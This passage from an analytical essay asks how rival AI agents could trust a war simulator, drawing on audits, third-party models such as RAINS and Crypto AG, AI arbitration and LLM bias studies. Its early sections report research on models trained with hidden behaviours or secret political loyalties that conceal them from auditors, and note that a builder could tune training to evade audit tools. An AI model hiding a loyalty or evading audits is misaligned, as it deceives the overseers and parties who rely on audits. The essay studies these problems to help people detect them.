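Even if full inspection is possible in principle, it may fail in practice. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what B would fear in a simulator. An AI auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

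The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it chatted with the models. It succeeded in 58% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read a model's internal activity, for which B would need the weights, did worse than the best tool. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

These figures may overstate how well an auditor in B's position would do. The AI auditor knew that every model was hiding something, while B would not, and nobody had designed the models to defeat a particular tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well tools for reading a model's internals work varies a lot with how researchers trained the behaviour into it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. A dishonest builder could try several training methods and keep whichever best hid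 the bias from the known tools. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a better auditor might find more.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied auditing without access to the weights. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the intended situations and almost never outside them. The researchers then tried five standard ways of exposing the loyalty, with 30 attempts per method on each model. No attempt worked unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and even then the best method worked in 17% of attempts.

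B would be in this better position, because it would know that a rigged simulator most likely favours A. An auditor could also keep repeating a question that works 17% of the time. But Lamerton and Roger could discard false alarms by hand because they knew the real secret, which B would not. When they mixed the planted training examples with much more ordinary data, no method worked in more than one attempt out of 30.

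Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that the monitor rated most worrying were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three rated most worrying was planted. More carefully disguised data might get past such a monitor, but B should still ask A to publish the training data along with the weights.

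### The same access, different skill

Even if both sides have the same files, the side with better tools will learn more from them. In *AuditBench*, some auditors tested a suspect model by giving it passages to continue. An auditor that had to write its own passages did no better than one that just chatted with the model. When a helper model wrote the passages, the success rate rose by more than 20 points, although the auditor had the same kind of access to the suspect model.

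The worked example about suspicion shows how much this difference matters. In it, B accepts a verdict of 60 if it puts the chance of tampering at 25% or less. If B first audits the simulator and finds nothing, its suspicion falls, and it falls further the more likely the audit was to catch tampering. The table assumes that an audit never raises a false alarm, and it uses three success rates from *AuditBench* for illustration.

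| Chance that the audit would catch tampering | Highest initial suspicion at which B accepts 60 after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| No audit | 25% |
| 22.2% (average on the hardest models) | 30% |
| 35.5% (chat only) | 34% |
| 58% (best tool) | 44% |
| 90% | 77% |

At today's success rates, a clean audit would reassure B if B was already close to accepting, but not if B thought tampering was more likely than not.

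Unequal skill at finding mistakes can also create bias, even without tampering. Suppose an honest simulator contains ten mistakes worth one point each, five favouring each side, and each side reports only the mistakes that hurt it. If A finds four of the five that hurt it and B finds only two, the corrections leave one mistake that favours B and three that favour A, so the verdict is two points too high for A. A neutral reviewer who reported every mistake would help, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on checking claims about AI systems, reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how a model was made.

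The better-equipped side could also use open weights to search for a literally true description of its forces that makes the simulator overestimate them. Both sides could prevent this by handing over sealed descriptions before the builder releases the weights.

### What a proof can establish

AI has made it easier to find flaws in ordinary code. *AViD Workshop 2026* cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser. At the workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could eliminate many such flaws. In formal verification, programmers write an exact specification of what the code should do, and software checks a proof that the code does it for every possible input.

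Such a proof would be a strong defence against programs like Åkesson's, because it covers rare conditions that a reviewer might never think to try. It could also show that swapping the two sides' names always turns a verdict of *v* into 100 − *v*, whereas a side-swap test can only check a sample of the possible descriptions. The two sides would still need a method such as double-compiling, or a proof that extends to the compiled program, to rule out Thompson's attack.

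A proof cannot show that the specification is a fair model of the conflict. Suppose A has 600 missiles, and B has 400 missiles and hackers who could disable half of A's. One specification gives each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the missiles, so A's chance is 60%. Another first removes the missiles that hackers would disable, which leaves A with 300 out of 700, so A's chance is 43%. Both specifications treat the names A and B identically, and a builder could prove that a program meets either of them. Choosing the first over the second would still lower B's chance by 17 points, and the sides would have to settle by argument whether the hackers could do what B says.

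Even writing the specification for a trained model is hard, because nobody can state exactly what the best forecast would be for every pair of armies. This is a reason to prefer a readable program even if a trained model would be somewhat more accurate. If war would harm the sides too little for them to tolerate the readable program's extra error, they might have to use the trained model despite the weaker checks.

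## A simulator supplied by a third party

If B cannot check a simulator well enough to trust it, and the two sides cannot agree on one to build together, they can ask an outsider to supply one. The outsider can also read both sides' secret descriptions without showing either to the other. But both sides then have to trust the outsider's motives as well as its skill. The evidence comes from computer models that outsiders supplied for talks between governments, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines, research on mediation, and the first AI tools for commercial arbitration.

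### What makes an outsider independent

Splitting the fee equally only partly addresses the worry that money could bias the outsider. Moving a verdict from 60 to 68 is worth 8% of everything in dispute to A, and A could offer the outsider most of that as a bribe, which would be more than any ordinary fee. To be deterred from accepting, the outsider would need to have more to lose from exposure than A could pay, and exposure would have to be fairly likely.

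The outsider's staff may also have loyalties unrelated to the fee. If the outsider is an AI system, it may favour a rival trained by the same developer.

An outsider might gain from one side's victory, or from the war itself. A third AI agent that competes with both A and B might want them to weaken each other. It would have no reason to favour either side, but it could return a verdict so lopsided that one of them was sure to refuse it.

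An outsider who might lean either way is not always safer for B than one who could only lean towards A. In the earlier example about suspicion, B thought there was a 20% chance that A was strong, and accepted a verdict of 60 despite a 20% chance that the simulator always returned that number. Now add a 20% chance that the outsider secretly favours B and always returns 40. A verdict of 60 rules out that possibility, so it can't reassure B. A true 60 now has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a false one has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which puts B exactly at the threshold for refusing. The two possible biases offset each other only if B commits beforehand to accepting the verdict, and then only slightly, because the average verdict falls from 47.2 to 46.4.

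Finally, an outsider that finds a problem must be free to report it. AI companies have recently negotiated terms for this with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of its employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

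These evaluators are only partly independent, because the company they assess controls their access and some of what the public reads. Similar terms would be riskier between two rivals. If A could redact its military secrets from the outsider's report, B couldn't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hid a missile count or a flaw that favoured A. A right to delay publication would help whichever side was growing stronger. The rivals could agree on a short list of facts that the outsider must always publish, such as any change to the program after both sides approved it.

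### The RAINS model and the acid rain talks

In the 1980s, governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain needed to cut the air pollution that caused acid rain. The wind carried sulphur dioxide across borders, so a country could suffer badly from pollution it had not produced. In 1983, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began building a computer model called RAINS to help the governments agree on who should cut what.

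RAINS combined estimates of each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, where the wind would carry them, and how much damage they would do. A user could choose an environmental target and ask for the cheapest set of cuts that would reach it. Officials could learn to use the model in a few hours.

IIASA had scientific funding from both East and West and a mix of nationalities among its researchers. According to Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, this protected its results from the suspicion that a purely Russian or Swedish team would have faced. IIASA also reviewed the input data with each country in long bilateral sessions and later put the model online.

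European governments had agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions by a flat 30%, and their negotiators were planning to follow this with a flat 60%. The costs and benefits of equal cuts would vary widely, even though the cuts looked fair. Soils formed from limestone neutralise acid, for example, while granite soils do not. The negotiators gradually accepted the idea of a critical load, the amount of acid that an ecosystem can absorb each year without lasting damage.

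In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare several plans. One would cut the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor changes, that plan became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving at several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts.

Hordijk had led the acid rain project at IIASA and was the institute's director-general when the article appeared, and Amann ran the later work on RAINS. Independent research on the talks also treats RAINS as a success, but gives much of the credit to the institutions around it. IIASA, the governments and the European Union adapted the model together over many years, and its builders and users both understood its limits. The model could not settle how to share the burden fairly. The countries that had pushed for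 the policy already had the technology, models and expertise to go with it, while latecomers, such as Spain in the sulphur talks, tended to see the policy as a constraint. Similarly, a neutral staff could build a war simulator around ideas that one side's developers had worked out years earlier and the other side had barely studied.

Bilateral review would suit a simulator in one respect, because A could correct the outsider's picture of its forces without B watching. But A could also exaggerate its forces to get a larger share, much as a country might exaggerate the cost of cutting its emissions to get a smaller cut, and B would have to rely on the outsider to notice. The governments also had an easier bargain to strike, because a better plan could save money for many of them at once and they could change it before signing. Once two rivals have agreed not to fight, any gain for A in the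 verdict is an equal loss for B.

### Models of seabed mining

Negotiators of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep ocean floor. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published a cost model of such mining in 1978. MIT was far from an ideal outsider, because the team's work came out of Sea Grant, a programme that the American government funds, and American companies hoped to do some of the mining.

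*Getting to Yes* (1981), a book on negotiation by Fisher and Ury, describes what happened. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted companies to pay $60 million for each site before they began mining. The United States wanted no initial fee, and its delegates had relied mainly on figures from the mining companies. The model showed that a company would have to pay the Indian fee about five years before it earned any revenue, which would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford some fee. Both countries changed their positions.

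Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examines this and three other uses of models in negotiations. Sebenius had worked with the American delegation, so the paper is partly an insider's view. A model that looks independent and credible lets negotiators abandon a position because of its results, without seeming to give in to an opponent. Sebenius also warns that a model may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash. The United States later refused to sign the convention, largely because of its rules on seabed mining, even though the model had helped with the fees.

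India could accept an American model partly because its results weakened the American position too. An outsider with ties to A could likewise earn some of B's trust by giving verdicts unfavorable to A in test cases. But a dishonest outsider could give such verdicts just to gain that trust, then favor A in the case that mattered.

The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, later faced the same question about payments, this time with several competing models. In 2018 its council commissioned a comparison of four, from a group of African states, a Chinese university, Germany's economics ministry and MIT. In the African model, mining companies earned an annual return of 27% if they paid a royalty of 2% for eight years and 4% afterwards. In the Chinese model, they earned 17% with a constant royalty of 2%. The African Group concluded that companies could afford a royalty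 of 20%, while the Chinese team concluded that they should pay no more than 2%.

The MIT team compared the four models itself, although it could inspect only its own. *Financial Regimes for Polymetallic Nodule Mining* (Kirchain, Field and Roth, 2019) describes how the team sent the other teams a questionnaire and follow-up questions, built copies of the African and Chinese models that reproduced the published results, and then changed one assumption at a time. The team found 21 differences. Two of them explained most of the African Group's optimism. Its model assumed that mines would work at full capacity from the first day, and it assumed a higher value for their metals than MIT's did. Allowing three years to reach full production and reducing the metals' value by 11% lowered the return from 27% to 18.7%.

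This method could help rivals who each have a simulator and won't show it to the other. An outsider could build a copy of each simulator from its answers, then find the few assumptions that account for most of the gap between them. The rivals would then have something specific to argue about. But the copies can be wrong. Kirchain and colleagues could check each of theirs against perhaps as few as two published results, and a saboteur could easily hide a flaw that did not affect those results.

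The comparison also gives a reason not to rely on simulators just because they agree. The Chinese and MIT models gave similar returns for the same royalty, 17.1% and 18.1%, but the closeness was partly luck. The Chinese team assumed lower costs, which raised the return, but also less valuable metals and an extra tax, which lowered it. In another case, these differences might not have cancelled out.

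The other three teams treated mining at sea and processing on land as one business. MIT treated them as separate, reasoning that the Authority could collect revenue only from the part at sea. This made no difference to a royalty on the metal, but under a tax on profits it would give the Authority a share of only the profits from mining at sea. Kirchain and colleagues said that they were not judging the models and had used MIT's values as the reference for convenience, but the comparison still measured the other models by how far they departed from MIT's.

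### Crypto AG, a neutral supplier with hidden owners

Crypto AG, based in Zug in neutral Switzerland, was a leading maker of cipher machines. More than 120 countries bought its equipment to protect their diplomatic and official messages. From June 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company in equal shares. The two agencies rigged the machines to read customers' messages, as DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports. During the Falklands War, they passed Argentine messages to Britain.

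The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had been helping American codebreakers long before the purchase. In the early 1950s one of them, his friend William Friedman, proposed that Hagelin sell most countries only machines that the United States could break. The US government twice rejected the deal, but according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, Hagelin behaved as if it had been agreed and sent the Americans details of his customers. A customer who investigated the company's ownership at that time would not have discovered this help, because Hagelin was a private businessman and no foreign agency owned the company.

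After 1970 the owners were well hidden, and the staff did not know who they were. Hagelin had already set up a chain of companies in Liechtenstein to avoid tax, with a law firm that would not discuss its clients' affairs. The agencies also used a Liechtenstein law firm, and the German company Siemens provided technical and business support. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, for espionage and held him for almost a year, although he was innocent. The BND left soon afterwards, in 1993 according to DW, though Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The CIA kept the company until 2018, and journalists revealed the full story in 2020.

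The customers could have interviewed honest Swiss engineers for years without learning that a foreign agency could read their messages. Using the machines for years didn't reveal it either, because the messages still arrived reliably. Similarly, when rival agents accept a war simulator's verdict, that verdict goes untested.

IIASA and Crypto AG both had backers in more than one country. IIASA's came from opposing blocs, so a bias towards one would have hurt the other. Crypto AG's were the CIA and the BND, allies with the same reason to spy on its customers. Two rivals should therefore care less about how many backers an outside supplier has than about whether those backers would object to each other's cheating.

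The Soviet Union and China, which could make their own ciphers, never bought from Crypto AG. The company's apparent neutrality was a selling point for its other customers, and that made the company worth corrupting, like the middle candidate in the earlier example of striking names.

### Whether anyone should believe a mediator who wants only peace

An outsider that took no bribes and favoured neither side could still have a motive to lie. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who cares only about preventing war will want to tell each side that its opponent is strong and ready to fight, because frightened sides make concessions. Each side knows this and ignores the warning, even when it is true.

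The numbers from the earlier example illustrate this. B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is strong and would win a fight with 60% probability, and an 80% chance that A is weak and would win with 40% probability. Fighting would take 10 points from B and 4 from A, so a strong A will accept as little as 56 points and a weak A as little as 36. B makes one final offer.

1. Without advice, B offers 36. It keeps 64 if A is weak and gets a war worth 30 if A is strong, for an average of 57.2. Offering 56 would leave it with only 44. The chance of war is therefore 20%.
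2. A mediator now studies A and judges its strength correctly 90% of the time. If B believed an honest report, it would offer 56 when it heard "strong" and 36 when it heard "weak". War would follow only when A was strong and the mediator mistook it for weak, which happens 2% of the time.
3. But suppose the mediator thinks A is weak. There is still a 2.7% chance that it is wrong. If it says "weak", there may be a war. If it says "strong", B offers 56, and A accepts whatever its strength.
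4. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore always says "strong". B expects this, learns nothing from it, and offers 36. The chance of war stays at 20%.

B would believe a warning from a mediator who wanted B to do well, because such a mediator would not make B lose about 19 points by calling A strong when A was weak. Kydd concluded that a side will believe advice to back down only from a mediator who is effectively on its side.

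Other political scientists disagreed about how widely this holds. Smith and Stam's *Mediation and Peacekeeping in a Random Walk Model of Civil and Interstate War* (2003) studied sides that start with different beliefs about who will win and learn from each battle. Smith and Stam too doubted that a mediator who wants the fighting to stop can change those beliefs just by talking. The statistical evidence is mixed. Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) found that mediation worked well and that impartial mediators did better than biased ones. Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) found that mediators succeeded more often when they knew more about the parties, and also when they were biased.

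These studies can't answer the question for a simulator. Mediators choose which disputes to enter, and a powerful one can offer money or threaten sanctions, so its success may have little to do with what it told the parties. Mediators who work on many disputes also have a reputation to protect, but this deters them from lying only if someone would eventually find out, which is unlikely when the lie prevents a war.

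Kydd's solution would not carry over easily either. B has to believe a verdict of 60 and A has to believe a verdict of 40, and no supplier can be on both sides. Each side could ask its own adviser to examine the outsider's simulator. B's adviser does not want B to give away territory, so B could believe its report that the 60 was sound. Like the forensic experts described earlier, each adviser would probably lean towards its own client, but that bias makes an unwelcome report more convincing.

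#### A program that both sides can check

Kydd's mediator learns the truth and then chooses what to say. A program can remove that choice if the outsider finalizes it before either side submits its description. Even a builder who badly wants peace can't then decide to exaggerate A's strength after seeing that A is weak. If both sides can read the program and confirm that the operator ran it, they don't need to believe anything the builder says.

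The builder's motives still matter while it is writing the program. The builder might give each side a hidden reserve of strength so that verdicts rarely make fighting look worthwhile, or shift verdicts towards what it expects both sides to accept. The sides would have a fair chance of finding such a rule in a short, readable program, but an inspector may miss even a deliberate backdoor in a trained model, so with a trained model they would have to trust the builder.

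Kydd's argument also applies to the inputs. If A shows its secret weapons only to the outsider, B can check the code but not the description of the weapons that goes into it. When the outsider assures B that A has 600 missiles, it is in the same position as Kydd's mediator, and B may suspect that it says so to keep the peace. An outsider is therefore least useful for vouching for secrets that the other side may not see, even though only an outsider can do this. B would have more reason to believe the outsider if it had to use a counting method that both sides had approved, and if B could send an observer who was able to pass on only an objection.

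### AI systems as arbitrators

Companies can already let an AI system draft the decision in some disputes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private arbitration, opened its AI arbitrator to construction cases in November 2025. It handles only disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and submit only documents, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. It built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

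Each party first checks that the system has summarised its case correctly. The system then analyses the evidence and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the draft. They therefore can't tell how much the arbitrator changed, and they can correct mistakes in the summary of their case but not in how the system weighed it. A simulator that worked this way would let A check the description of itself but not the model of conflict.

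The AAA estimates that the system saves 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost, but parties have been slow to use it. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA says that nobody would trust an arbitrator that returned an answer two seconds after someone pressed a button. A war simulator would answer about that quickly, although the speed might bother rival AI agents less than it bothers people.

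In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) announced a second product, *Resolution Simulator*, which is closer to a simulator. It lets one party upload the arguments and evidence for both sides and returns a simulated decision with reasons. No human arbitrator takes part, and the decision is not binding. The AAA suggests that companies use it to find weaknesses in their case or decide whether to settle. But a company will probably argue its own side better than its opponent's. If both parties used the tool separately, each might receive a simulated victory, which would leave them further from a settlement than before. Two rival agents could avoid this by giving the program a single file containing each side's own account.

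The law is still unsettled on whether an AI system may decide a dispute alone. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that American courts might not enforce an award if no human had signed off on it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) also describes a case in which a customer of the games company Valve accused an American Arbitration Association (AAA) arbitrator of using ChatGPT to reach a decision. A federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without ruling on the accusation. California enacted a bill on AI in legal work on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Shortly before, Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* noted that the bill still contained a provision to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The AAA had opposed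 the bill, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

#### The Quebec award

In April 2026 a Canadian judge annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had apparently let an AI system do the reasoning. This seems to be the first such annulment by a state court, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. A care home operator in Montreal had claimed about $1.2 million for beds it said it had kept available without payment. The arbitrator, whom both parties had chosen from a list of ten, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because notice of it came too late.

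The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned an arbitrator whose reasoning relied entirely on fictitious authorities. One was an article that nobody could find, and the others were decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Judge Martin Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to check the result. The parties had chosen a person to judge their dispute and were entitled to that person's judgement. Sheehan ordered them to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

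The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award because the parties had not received the procedure they had agreed to, and because a proper check of the sources might have changed the arbitrator's mind. The judge did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and said that a minor use, or one that affected a less important point, might not invalidate an award. He also did not find that the arbitrator had reached the wrong result. He rejected a separate argument that the result was contrary to public policy, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again.

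Two agents who had openly agreed to let a program decide could not make the same complaint, but they could complain if the supplier ran a different program or let someone else adjust the verdict. The losing side in Quebec could discover the fault by looking up a few references. A verdict of 60 has no references, so the supplier would have to give the loser something else to check, such as a record of the run.

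Rival agents might also have no court to annul a bad verdict, so they would have to agree on what makes a verdict void and who decides. If the grounds are too broad, the losing side will always find one that applies. To annul a decision, Quebec's courts require a serious breach of the agreed procedure and consider whether it could have affected the result. They refuse to reopen the merits. A similar rule would let B escape a verdict if the supplier had changed the program after B approved it, but not merely because B still thought its own forecast was better.

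## Whether AI models take sides, and how to test for it

A simulator supplied by an outsider with no stake in a war may still favour one side, because the AI model inside it can have leanings that nobody chose. Researchers have found that many models favour text that they or related models wrote, and that some lean towards the outlook of the country where they were developed. In these experiments, models graded answers, rated products or reacted to political statements, but did not forecast wars. The case for the tests rivals could run on a simulator relies mostly on arithmetic.

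### Models that grade their own work

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. If a model prefers its own answer, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing answers of equal quality.

Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often it picked a particular answer both times when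 other models had written both answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Models that judged better were not reliably fairer. Of the thirteen that could usually tell a good answer from a much worse one, six favoured themselves by more than eight points and four favoured others by more than eight. So even if B knows that a simulator runs on a model from A's developer, it has to test that particular model rather than assume it favours A.

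These results depend on the two scoring models being right about which answers were equally good. Three people sorted 1,000 answers that were hard to tell apart and agreed with the scoring models on about 80% of pairs.

Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for how well each model could judge the answers. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers.

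Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes one explanation for self-preference, which is that a model gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, and its own writing is very predictable to it. A model may also favour the style of another model whose output it learned from. A third party acting in good faith could therefore still bias a simulator towards A by training it on text that A's model wrote.

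Hiding the author's name does little to stop models from favouring answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions. They ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and favoured the other answer from their own family by about as much. Revealing which model had written each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so the models must have been responding mainly to something in the answers themselves.

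This kind of bias could affect a war forecast if each side writes its own description. Writing style doesn't change the number of missiles a side has, but a model may find a battle plan more convincing if it is written the way the model would write it. The sides could reduce this risk by using a standard form with as little free text as possible. Judging each part of a description separately may also help. When Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. A simulator could similarly assess supplies, weapons and communications one at a time.

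### Models that know which side is theirs

Names influence a model's answers much more once it has an identity of its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names of AI models. They used a version for programmers that did not reliably identify itself, and it showed no preference between GPT and Gemini. When a one-line instruction identified it as ChatGPT, 94% of its answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2% when it was identified as Gemini. Models also favoured a made-up name, Kingo, when told it was theirs.

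The effect was smaller in practical decisions, but it was still there. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale:

| What GPT-4o was told | Rating if the chatbot ran on GPT | Rating if it ran on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT" | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| "You are Gemini" | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Across all the practical decisions in the study, the models' answers favoured the option linked to their assigned identity about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

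In these decisions the models had to judge how well a technology would work, which is closer to forecasting a war than grading prose is. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, it would be sensible for the operator to give the simulator no identity and not to rely on telling it to be fair. An agent that already acts for A is a poor choice to run the forecast, for much the same reason that an expert hired by A would be.

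### Lean towards a developer's country

Rival agents might represent different countries or have developers in different countries. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one on seven disputes between the United States and China. Each model had to agree or disagree with a statement and with its reverse. For example, one statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse was that the commitment would do more to undermine it. If a model agrees with both statements, its answers cancel out, so only a consistent opinion affects its score.

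On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States), the five Chinese models all scored below zero and averaged −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. After a correction for the number of tests, four Chinese models had a statistically significant lean and no American model did. The gap between the two groups was largest on Taiwan, at 1.5 points, and was almost zero on the role of the dollar. *Echoes of Power* (2025), a smaller comparison, put 50 questions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that each reflected the outlook of its home country.

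Language mattered about as much as where the developer was based. All 11 models gave answers more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Answers in Portuguese were only 0.12 points more favourable to China than those in English, so most of the shift was specific to Mandarin.

A model whose answers favor China's position on Taiwan will not necessarily predict that China would win a war over it. People often expect their own side to win, so models trained on their writing might learn both to favor a side and to predict that it will win, but Guey and colleagues did not test this. The sides can easily check a simulator for the language effect by translating the same descriptions into several languages and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it moves from 60 to 66 when the text is in Mandarin, at least one of those figures is wrong.

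### The side-swap test

In a side-swap test, the operator runs the simulator twice on the same two forces, swapping the sides' names the second time. Suppose the simulator gives A's forces a 64% chance of winning under A's name and a 56% chance under B's name. The label bias is half the difference, or 4 points, and the corrected estimate is the average, 60%. If fighting would lose each side 10% of the value of what is in dispute, B would accept a settlement giving A either 60% or 64% of it. If fighting would lose each side only 2%, B would accept giving A 60% but should refuse 64%, so the correction could prevent a war.

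With a hundred simulated wars under each name, an eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. With ten thousand, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 1.4 points.

Averaging also assumes that the label raises or lowers the result by the same number of points. This is roughly true near even odds but less so in a one-sided war. For example, results of 97% and 85% average to 91%, but if the label actually multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the correct figure is 93%.

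The order in which the simulator reads the descriptions can also affect its forecast. The smallest model in the study by Yang and colleagues almost always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Suppose the best forecast for A's forces is 60, A's name adds 4 points and B's subtracts 4, and coming first adds 3 while coming second subtracts 3. If A's forces come first in both runs, the forecasts are 67 under A's name and 59 under B's, and the average of 63 is still 3 points too high. If the names and the order change together, the forecasts are 67 and 53, which average 60. Running all four combinations of name and order would show how much each effect contributes.

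With a language model, it is also worth asking for both sides' chances in separate runs. A model that tends to say yes might give A a 66% chance of winning in one run and B a 46% chance in the other. The second answer implies 54% for A, so the two estimates for A again average 60%. Guey and colleagues used the same method to separate opinion from agreeableness.

#### What swapping names leaves in place

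The test can't detect a mistake about the forces themselves. Suppose only A has drones, and the simulator overrates them, adding 8 points to A's chance of winning. The drones stay with the rest of A's forces when the names change, so the error appears in both runs. The table assumes the best forecast for A's forces is 60.

| Fault in the simulator | Result under A's name | Result under B's name | Corrected figure |
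|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Favours A's name by 4 points | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Overrates drones by 8 points | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Both faults | 72 | 64 | 68 |

A simulator that overrates drones looks as fair under swapping as one with no faults. Removing the drones from the description would show how much they affect the verdict. If A's chance falls from 68% to 50%, the drones add 18 percentage points to the simulator's estimate. B could argue that they should add only 10, but swapping cannot show which figure is right.

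Changing the names may also fail to hide each side's identity. A model might recognise A from the location of its bases, the names of its weapons or its style of writing. The operator could replace some of these clues, but the location of a base affects the war, so removing it would make the forecast worse.

### Testing on past conflicts

The rivals would need evidence from real fighting to find out whether drones are worth 18 points. They could give the simulator descriptions of past conflicts and compare its forecasts with what happened. If the simulator is accurate, the side it favours should win about 60% of the conflicts where it gives that side a 60% chance.

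This takes a lot of conflicts. For a proportion *p* in *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Near even odds, *p* is 0.5, and a margin of plus or minus 5 points requires *n* to be 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384. The number rises quickly if the sides need more precision:

| Comparable, independent conflicts | 95% margin near even odds |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points |
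| 96 | ±10 points |
| 384 | ±5 points |
| 2,401 | ±2 points |

With 30 conflicts, B could not rule out a bias of 15 points. If fighting would take only 2 points from each side, even 384 conflicts would be too few to show that a verdict was close enough.

There have not been hundreds of comparable wars. Counting battles instead of wars gives a larger sample, but battles in the same war share armies and commanders. Suppose the rivals use 384 battles, 12 from each of 32 wars, and results within a war have a correlation of 0.2. The battles carry about as much information as 120 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 9 points.

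A language model's training data may also include the outcomes of past wars. If the data includes Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905, the model can forecast a Japanese victory even if it has learned nothing about what decides wars. The rivals could disguise the countries or use only conflicts that happened after the model's training, but the model might still identify the countries, and there are few recent conflicts.

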